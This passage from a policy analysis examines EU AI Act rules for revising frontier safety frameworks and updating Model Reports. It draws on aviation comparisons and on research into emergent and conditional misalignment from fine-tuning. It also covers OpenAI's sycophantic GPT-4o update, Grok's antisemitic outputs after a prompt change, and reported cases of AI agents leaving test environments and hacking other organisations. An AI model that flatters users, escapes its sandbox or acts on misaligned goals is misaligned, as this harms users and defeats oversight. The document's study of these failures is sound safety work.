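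The same document had a much stricter rule for models at the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it expected to revise the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was revising the document. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions before the release.

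A company can therefore be rewriting its strictest rule just as a model triggers it. If OpenAI had confirmed a revised Framework under the Code on 1 September, the AI Office would have been entitled to see it by 8 September, five days after the release.

### How the airline rule would treat these revisions

Applied to the developers' policies, the airline rule on safety policies and lines of accountability gives the following results:

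| Revision | Prior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Probably not | It changes a security requirement, not the overall policy |
| Anthropic drops the commitment to pause, February 2026 | Yes | It changes the principle for deciding whether to proceed |
| Anthropic lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve external reviewers, April 2026 | Yes | It changes who is accountable for a safety decision |
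| OpenAI adds the clause on rivals, April 2025 | Yes | It changes a safety principle and creates a way to lower safeguards later |

The third revision, which strengthened outside oversight, would have had to wait for approval, but the first, which relaxed a requirement, probably wouldn't have. The aerodrome rule might have required approval for the footnote, because a security standard is similar to a certification basis.

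OpenAI's clause resembles an approved change procedure. An authority that approved it would in effect be approving future reductions in safeguards without being able to know how large they would be, so it would probably want to limit them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Under the airline rule, that version would have needed approval if it changed the company's safety principles or who is accountable for them. The version number alone doesn't show whether it did, so an official would have to compare the text with the previous version.

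Requiring approval would also have slowed developers down. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, two of them only 27 days after the previous version. Under the 30-day filing period that British airlines follow, it would have had to apply for approval of version 3.2 by 30 March, three days before version 3.1 took effect. Anthropic could have combined some of the changes, as airlines do, but that would have left known ambiguities in place for longer.

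### What the AI Office could check a revision against

An aviation authority can check a change against detailed requirements, whereas the Code's requirements mostly concern the form of a Framework. For each specified risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory chooses where to set the tiers and which safeguards go with them, so two signatories could satisfy Measure 4.1 while accepting very different levels of risk.

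OpenAI's own documents differ in this way. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Those figures match the definition in California law, which suggests legislators can set a common minimum for at least some of these terms.

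Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Some of the developers' choices look technical but depend on values. When OpenAI tested Astra, for instance, it counted refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating the model's capabilities to missing one. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and require them to state and justify each one. Officials could then compare companies, and see when one changed its position, without first setting a standard for everyone.

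The comparison with airlines works better for accountability. An airline's safety policy is also fairly general, and authorities can still approve changes to it. Officials at the AI Office could check whether a revised Framework still identifies who may accept a risk, or whether the same executive now proposes and approves changes, without deciding how dangerous a model may be. Judging Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment would be harder, because officials would need their own view of when a developer should stop. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

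Without such a view, officials could only compare each revision with the version it replaced. They would notice when a company weakened a commitment, but the company with the strictest Framework would need permission for the most changes, while one that had promised little could carry on as before. Developers would then have a reason to promise less in their first Framework. Airlines have less room to do this because they must all meet the same minimum requirements before they can fly.

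## Updating the Model Report when a model changes

A signatory can start using a revised Framework and show it to the AI Office a few days later. The Code is stricter about changes to a model. If a planned change undermines the signatory's reasons for accepting the model's risks, the signatory must finish a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before offering the change to customers. But officials may not see the updated report until customers are already using the new version.

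### Quick tests and the full assessment

Between major assessments, signatories rely largely on the "lighter-touch model evaluations" that Measure 1.2 has them run at the trigger points in their Frameworks. Besides training computation and user access, Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these points on time, stage of development, the computing power available while the model runs, or the tools it can reach. A company could, for instance, run automated tests every month and before connecting the model to any new tool.

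A change that meets none of the company's triggers may go untested. If a company's only trigger is the amount of training computation, it won't test the model again when it adds a web browser, because adding one takes no training. The company has to justify its triggers in the Framework, so the AI Office can look for such gaps.

The quick tests are meant to show whether the company should look more closely. They don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, which require serious efforts to bring out everything the model can do. The company must also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. This monitoring normally includes giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company generally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business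 days.

If the results are worrying, the company widens its assessment or carries out the full process:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in the Framework.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again.

The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce them first, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

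### Five reasons to update the report

A signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 lists five examples of such grounds. The situations in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ground | Possible situation |
|---|---|
| A condition that the company named in the report has come true | The report assumed that nobody could bypass a filter for biological questions, and a researcher publishes a way to do it |
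| The model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or affordances (such as access to tools) have changed or will change materially | The company trains the model further and lets it run code |
| The model's use, or the systems it is built into, have changed or will change materially | Power companies start using the model to control equipment |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A competitor's similar model breaks into another company's network |
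| New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | A new prompting method doubles the model's score on an old test |

Only the second ground is mainly about the model itself, so a report can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. The first ground depends on what the company wrote earlier. Under Measure 7.2, the report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Boeing reused old assumptions about pilots' reactions for the 737 MAX without formally validating them. A written list of such conditions gives engineers something to check a new version against, provided the company thought of the right ones.

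A company whose model is involved in a serious incident must report the incident to the AI Office and update its Model Report. If the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send its initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement, but it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the Model Report.

The Code doesn't define "materially", just as the aircraft rules don't define "appreciable", so the company makes the first judgement. For example, the report must include the system prompt, so any rewording of the prompt makes that part outdated. The company must update the report at that point only if the rewording undermines its justification for accepting the risks. That can be hard to predict, because small changes sometimes have large effects.

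### Changes the company makes itself

If a company deliberately changes a model, it must complete the full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed version on the market. The allowance of a reasonable time doesn't apply in this case.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design the tests and analyse the results. A company that starts testing only when training ends should expect to wait about four weeks, or less if some earlier results still apply. The wait resembles the internal approval that Belgian aerodromes must give their own changes, but the requirements for the AI company's assessment are much more specific.

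### The six-month update and its exceptions

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, based on a new full assessment. It can skip this update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
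- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

These exceptions apply only to the regular update. A company whose model hasn't changed must still update the report if, for example, a new attack defeats its safeguards. The second exception depends on a launch date, and the Code has no rule for a delayed launch. The company would presumably have to update the report immediately.

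The third exception involves a comparison with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, another model is then similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

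- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error. The company can disregard a minor increase in capabilities if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
- There is no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that is likely to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk is higher.

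The company has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

This exception is probably more useful for smaller, cheaper versions than for a new flagship, which will usually score higher than its predecessor. It also has two weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. And it is unclear whether a version released under the exception can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could release a series of slightly more capable versions until the newest is far more capable than the last model it fully assessed. Unlike EASA's guidance on aircraft design, the Code has no explicit rule for adding up successive changes.

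### When the AI Office receives the report

Measure 7.7 sets different deadlines for the first report and for updates:

| Document | Deadline for giving the AI Office access |
|---|---|
| First Model Report | By the time the company places the model on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Either of these, if the company uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report "without delay" |

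As with the Framework, the five days begin when the company confirms the update, that is, when the report has received the approvals the company's own procedures require.

The delay is available only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the signatory's justification for accepting the risks and any information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape. It can leave out the evaluation results, sample outputs and external evaluators' reports, so for up to three weeks officials could have the signatory's argument without most of the evidence for it.

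The good-faith condition is the closest this procedure comes to requiring consent, but it applies to the late report, not to the change to the model. Measure 7.7 doesn't explain how a company finds out whether it meets the condition, so asking before relying on the delay would be sensible.

### An update released in September 2027

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which released its first model on 15 March 2027, has trained that model further on long programming tasks and wants to let it run code and browse the web. The Code gives both further training and additional tools as examples of how a model can change materially. The company plans to release the new version on 1 September, and no public holidays intervene.

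| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Training ends and the full assessment begins | 2 August 2027 |
| Evaluations end after 20 business days | 27 August |
| Company completes and confirms the updated Model Report | 31 August |
| Customers get the new version | 1 September |
| Last day for giving the AI Office the updated report | 7 September |
| Next regular update falls due, if the company hasn't provided one since March | 15 September |

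Customers could use the new version for six days before officials saw the report. If the company had finished and confirmed the report a week earlier, on 24 August, the deadline would have been 31 August, the day before the release. The timing of the company's own approval therefore determines whether the AI Office gets the report before customers get the new version. Under the air traffic rules, a provider would have had to notify the authority before making the change, and the authority could have decided to review it first.

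Officials should at least have a rough idea of upcoming changes, because each Model Report has to outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The March report should have mentioned the extra training if the company was already planning it, but it couldn't have included the results of tests from August.

The periods become harder to combine if the company uses the permitted delay:

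- **Starting point:** If the 15 business days begin when the first five run out, the full report is due on 28 September. If they begin at confirmation, it is due on 21 September. The Code lets a company delay "providing" the report by up to 15 business days, which fits the later date better.
- **Purpose:** The delay exists "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". This model has been on the market since March, so the company might not qualify, although the same sentence expressly covers updates.
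- **Regular update:** Both possible dates fall after 15 September. The Code doesn't specify whether an interim report is enough to meet the six-month deadline.

Even without the delay, the Code could be read to let the company postpone the deadline, though that reading would be hard to defend. The company must have "completed" the update before the release, but the five days run from confirmation. On this reading, it could finish writing the report on 31 August, release the model the next day and leave the board's approval until 10 September, which would move the deadline to 17 September. But signatories have to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a report still awaiting approval is hardly complete.

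A company can avoid these questions by confirming the report before the release and sending it to the AI Office the same day.

### Whether it is still the same model

The deadline also depends on whether the release is an update or a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the same developer later does with the result, before or after release, is part of the same model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the developer's own further work never creates a new model.

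Under the aircraft rules, a sufficiently extensive design change requires a new type certificate. By contrast, an AI developer could greatly increase a model's abilities through later training and sell it under a new name, and it would still count as the same model. The developer would have to carry out a full assessment whether the release was a new model or an update. But it must provide the report on a new model by the release date, while it may be able to deliver an updated report afterwards. An official classifying a release should therefore check which pre-training run it came from rather than rely on the product name.

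The Commission says that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the merging of weights make it hard to say where one model ends. It therefore interprets "model" broadly, without a separate test for each technique.

An update can also move an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class. Developers have to keep track of training computation throughout a model's life cycle, and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that they will reach it. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and plans to use another 3 × 10²⁴ for later training:

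8 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵

The developer has to notify the Commission once it knows about the second figure. The count includes computation used to generate non-public training data, even samples the developer discarded. It doesn't include computation used only to evaluate the model.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as indicating such a change if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

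The modifier may not know that figure. If it can't estimate it either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵. Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations:

- If the modifier knows this, its limit is 2 × 10²⁵.
- If it doesn't know, its limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or one-sixth as much.

A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. In July 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might reach the limit, but expected more to do so as companies used more computation.

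The European Commission's two explanations of the limit differ slightly. In its guidelines, computation is only an indicator of a significant change, while its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third limit. A company that uses very little computation to remove a model's safeguards could therefore count as a provider under the guidelines, because it may have changed the systemic risk significantly, but not under the FAQ's wording.

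Customers often fine-tune a model through the original developer's interface, without holding the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. A developer that offers this service may therefore have to treat customers' fine-tuning as a change to its own model.

### Whether the texts are current

The Commission doesn't appear to have amended the Code or the guidelines in 2026. In May, the official page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) still showed the version of 18 July 2025. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Code but mentioned no revision of it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that an amending law, the AI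 Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions. Neither change concerns Model Reports.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and can amend or withdraw them, so a compliance officer should check for a new version before relying on the one-third indicator.

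### What the AI Office can do after a release

In the example, officials who had doubts about the September update could use the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026:

| Provision | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request information | Ask for the full results of the August tests |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model | Test the new version with its code and web tools |
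| Article 93 | Request measures from the provider | Seek stronger safeguards or a recall |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission may reduce a fine if a company has kept its commitments under the Code, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that compliance doesn't rule out a fine. Companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's life cycle, because officials will know less about how these companies comply.

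The Commission can choose not to use its powers against an AI developer, whereas the CAA must act against an organisation that skips a required approval.

Its decision will depend partly on how well officials can check a company's claims. In the open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as computation and evaluation results. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has taken a step in this direction by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

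### The first enforcement steps

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 providers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), although the Commission didn't publish a full list. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk.

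In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. By late November it had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary of a press report, the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. A Model Report updated after a serious incident should cover some of those changes. Signatories only have to publish summaries of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials already had such an update.

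On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Neither had opened when Stanciuc (2026) covered the report two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

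The investigations would face a legal difficulty because the incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both reported in October. Huxiu's article argues that the duties apply only once a provider has placed the model on the market. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

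The Commission's definition of a model may help it. If a version under test comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, the guidelines treat it as part of that model's life cycle, and the duty to assess risk continuously would cover it. If the version comes from a new run and the developer hasn't yet released any version from that run, the research exemption is a much stronger defence.

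## Telling whether a model update matters for safety

Developers can't tell from the size of a change whether it undermines their Model Report. In several experiments and two incidents in 2025, a few thousand training examples, an extra training signal or three lines of instructions affected a model's behaviour much more than their size suggested.

### Model, surrounding system and product

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to a model in service into three layers:

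| Layer | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| Model | Further training, distillation, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) |
| Surrounding system | System prompt, safety filters, search functions, tools, computing budget, or routing (the rules that decide which model answers a request) |
| Product | Different behaviour in the chatbot and the API, or switching models in the middle of a conversation |

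Other companies' software uses a model through its API. Users use all the layers at once and often can't tell which one has changed. The developer needs to know which one it was, because a test of the model alone won't reveal a fault in the system prompt, and a test through the API may not show how the chatbot behaves.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules focus mainly on the model layer. This description is more accurate for the Commission's one-third indicator than for the Code, which also covers new tools and uses.

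An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can behave differently as it accumulates memories, even if nobody updates it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines when such drift becomes a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. By early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on how this rule applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace their drift.

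### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The best evidence that a narrow change can have broad effects comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that had security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

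The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

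*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Later replications used the same training recipe for secure and insecure code, so the harmless and harmful updates involved the same amount of training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a developer that relies on people to spot bad training data may miss the slightly more harmful kind.

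Other models vary a great deal in whether training on insecure code makes them misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models twice each and compared secure with insecure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three did so once. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

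Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, after training on insecure code, alignment was lower in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. The good results for small models therefore offer little reassurance about the largest ones.

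Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A developer that saves and tests intermediate versions can look for a good stopping point.

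### Clean test results that hide the problem

Developers rarely train a model only on bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the same general questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
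|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer that used only the normal format would have considered the GPT-4o versions almost perfectly safe. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

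This also weakens a reassuring result from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples, and their models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data. The 200-example repair may have worked only for the kind of question Wang and colleagues tested.

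In all these experiments, researchers deliberately used bad data. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text that people had written naturally, they found broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. An ordinary update is therefore unlikely to turn a model malicious, but neither a small amount of training nor clean results on a standard test can rule that out.

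### More computing power for the same model

A developer can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by letting it work for longer. Evaluators measure how long a model works in tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with different token budgets. The fourth row comes from an earlier AISI study of seven models.

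| Task | Increase in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% better performance |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | About 22% better performance |
| Narrow hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | Length of task that the best models can do rises from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% |
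| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

The length of a hacking task is the time a skilled person would need for it, and the figures are for tasks that the models complete 80% of the time. On such tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose each doubling adds five points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, or about 4.3 doublings:

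log₂(50 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 4.3
4.3 × 5 ≈ 22 percentage points

If a developer tests a model with a small compute budget and later raises the limit for customers, its evaluation may understate what customers can do with the model. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so comparing two versions on a small budget can hide much of the difference between them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when scores stop rising with a larger budget, the model may have hit a time limit or a cap on the number of steps rather than the limit of its ability.

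Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If a developer adds a code tool in one update and raises the computing budget in another, the combined effect may therefore be larger than separate tests of each update would show.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic in ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

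A week later, the company explained how the update had got through its checks, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
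| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one in its release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it also relied on users' approval. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

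By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. Changing the prompt was quicker than restoring the model, which makes it useful in an emergency. It also lets a company alter a model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people overnight.

OpenAI then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its release process. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

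### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that users of the social network X can call on in their posts. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), written by members of both houses of Congress, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

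The cause was a change to code that fed into the chatbot, not a new model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI made the change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, unintentionally adding a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company disabled Grok on X about 16 hours later.

xAI's full statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. To find the harmful ones, the company ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system and see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Those two sound harmless, but on X they led Grok to match the tone of hateful threads instead of refusing to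 join in.

xAI said it normally tests the underlying model first and then the whole chatbot, including its prompt and tools. It didn't explain whether the July code change had gone through these tests. Afterwards it simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. It could have run a similar simulation before the release.

The company had also edited Grok's published system prompt a day or two earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The New York Times tested Grok and found that xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Because the two changes came so close together,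 outsiders could hardly tell which one had caused a particular answer.

In May 2025, after Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised to stop anyone from modifying the prompts without review. The July instructions entered the prompt through other code, so a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt itself might have missed them.

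xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) now lists four points at which the company may run smaller evaluations. They include the release of an updated model, a serious incident and an integration that materially increases risk. The July change didn't involve an updated model. Before the incident, it would have met one of these conditions only if someone at xAI had already realised that it was risky.

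### Matching a model to its evaluation

OpenAI and xAI explained their updates after the updates had gone wrong. Abraham and Bucknall looked at how much developers normally disclose. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without corresponding public disclosure.

They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API on 29 questions worth a total of 37 points. The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI came first with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each got 15, AI21 got 12, and Meta got 8.

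| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general model name stands for | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |

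Most of these companies publish substantial safety tests, but outsiders can't confirm that the results apply to the model they are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of them it tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

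Anthropic came closest, because it says it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores among several internal versions, and outsiders still have to trust the version name that the API returns.

Developers also announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine companies have a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe changes in behaviour. None of the seven companies that run a chatbot discloses which exact version the chatbot uses at a given time.

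Abraham and Bucknall also used a separate four-point scale to score seven companies that host other developers' models. Six scored 3, and Fireworks AI scored 2. Only Together AI discloses how it has quantised each model. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys access.

Outsiders could test the models themselves, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or might be used against it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

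One researcher did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so the exact ranking deserves less confidence than the large gaps. They searched for counterexamples on each question where every company scored zero. They used only public information, so a zero doesn't mean that a company lacks internal records. The AI Office could request such records, but customers and researchers usually can't.

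### Three triggers and two incidents

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- **Capability trigger:** The developer must fully re-evaluate a model if its benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, it refuses requests very differently on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gains a new dangerous capability.
- **Drift trigger:** The developer must update its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
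- **Component trigger:** The developer must disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools, routing or computing budget within a fixed period.

To measure drift, a developer can convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compare the old and new versions statistically. The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so nobody can calculate exactly what the triggers would have caught in 2025. But the published accounts of the two incidents allow a rough test:

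| Trigger | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably not met, since OpenAI reported no new dangerous capability and the fault wasn't about refusals | Probably met if the safety tests included hostile threads, because Grok stopped refusing to join in |
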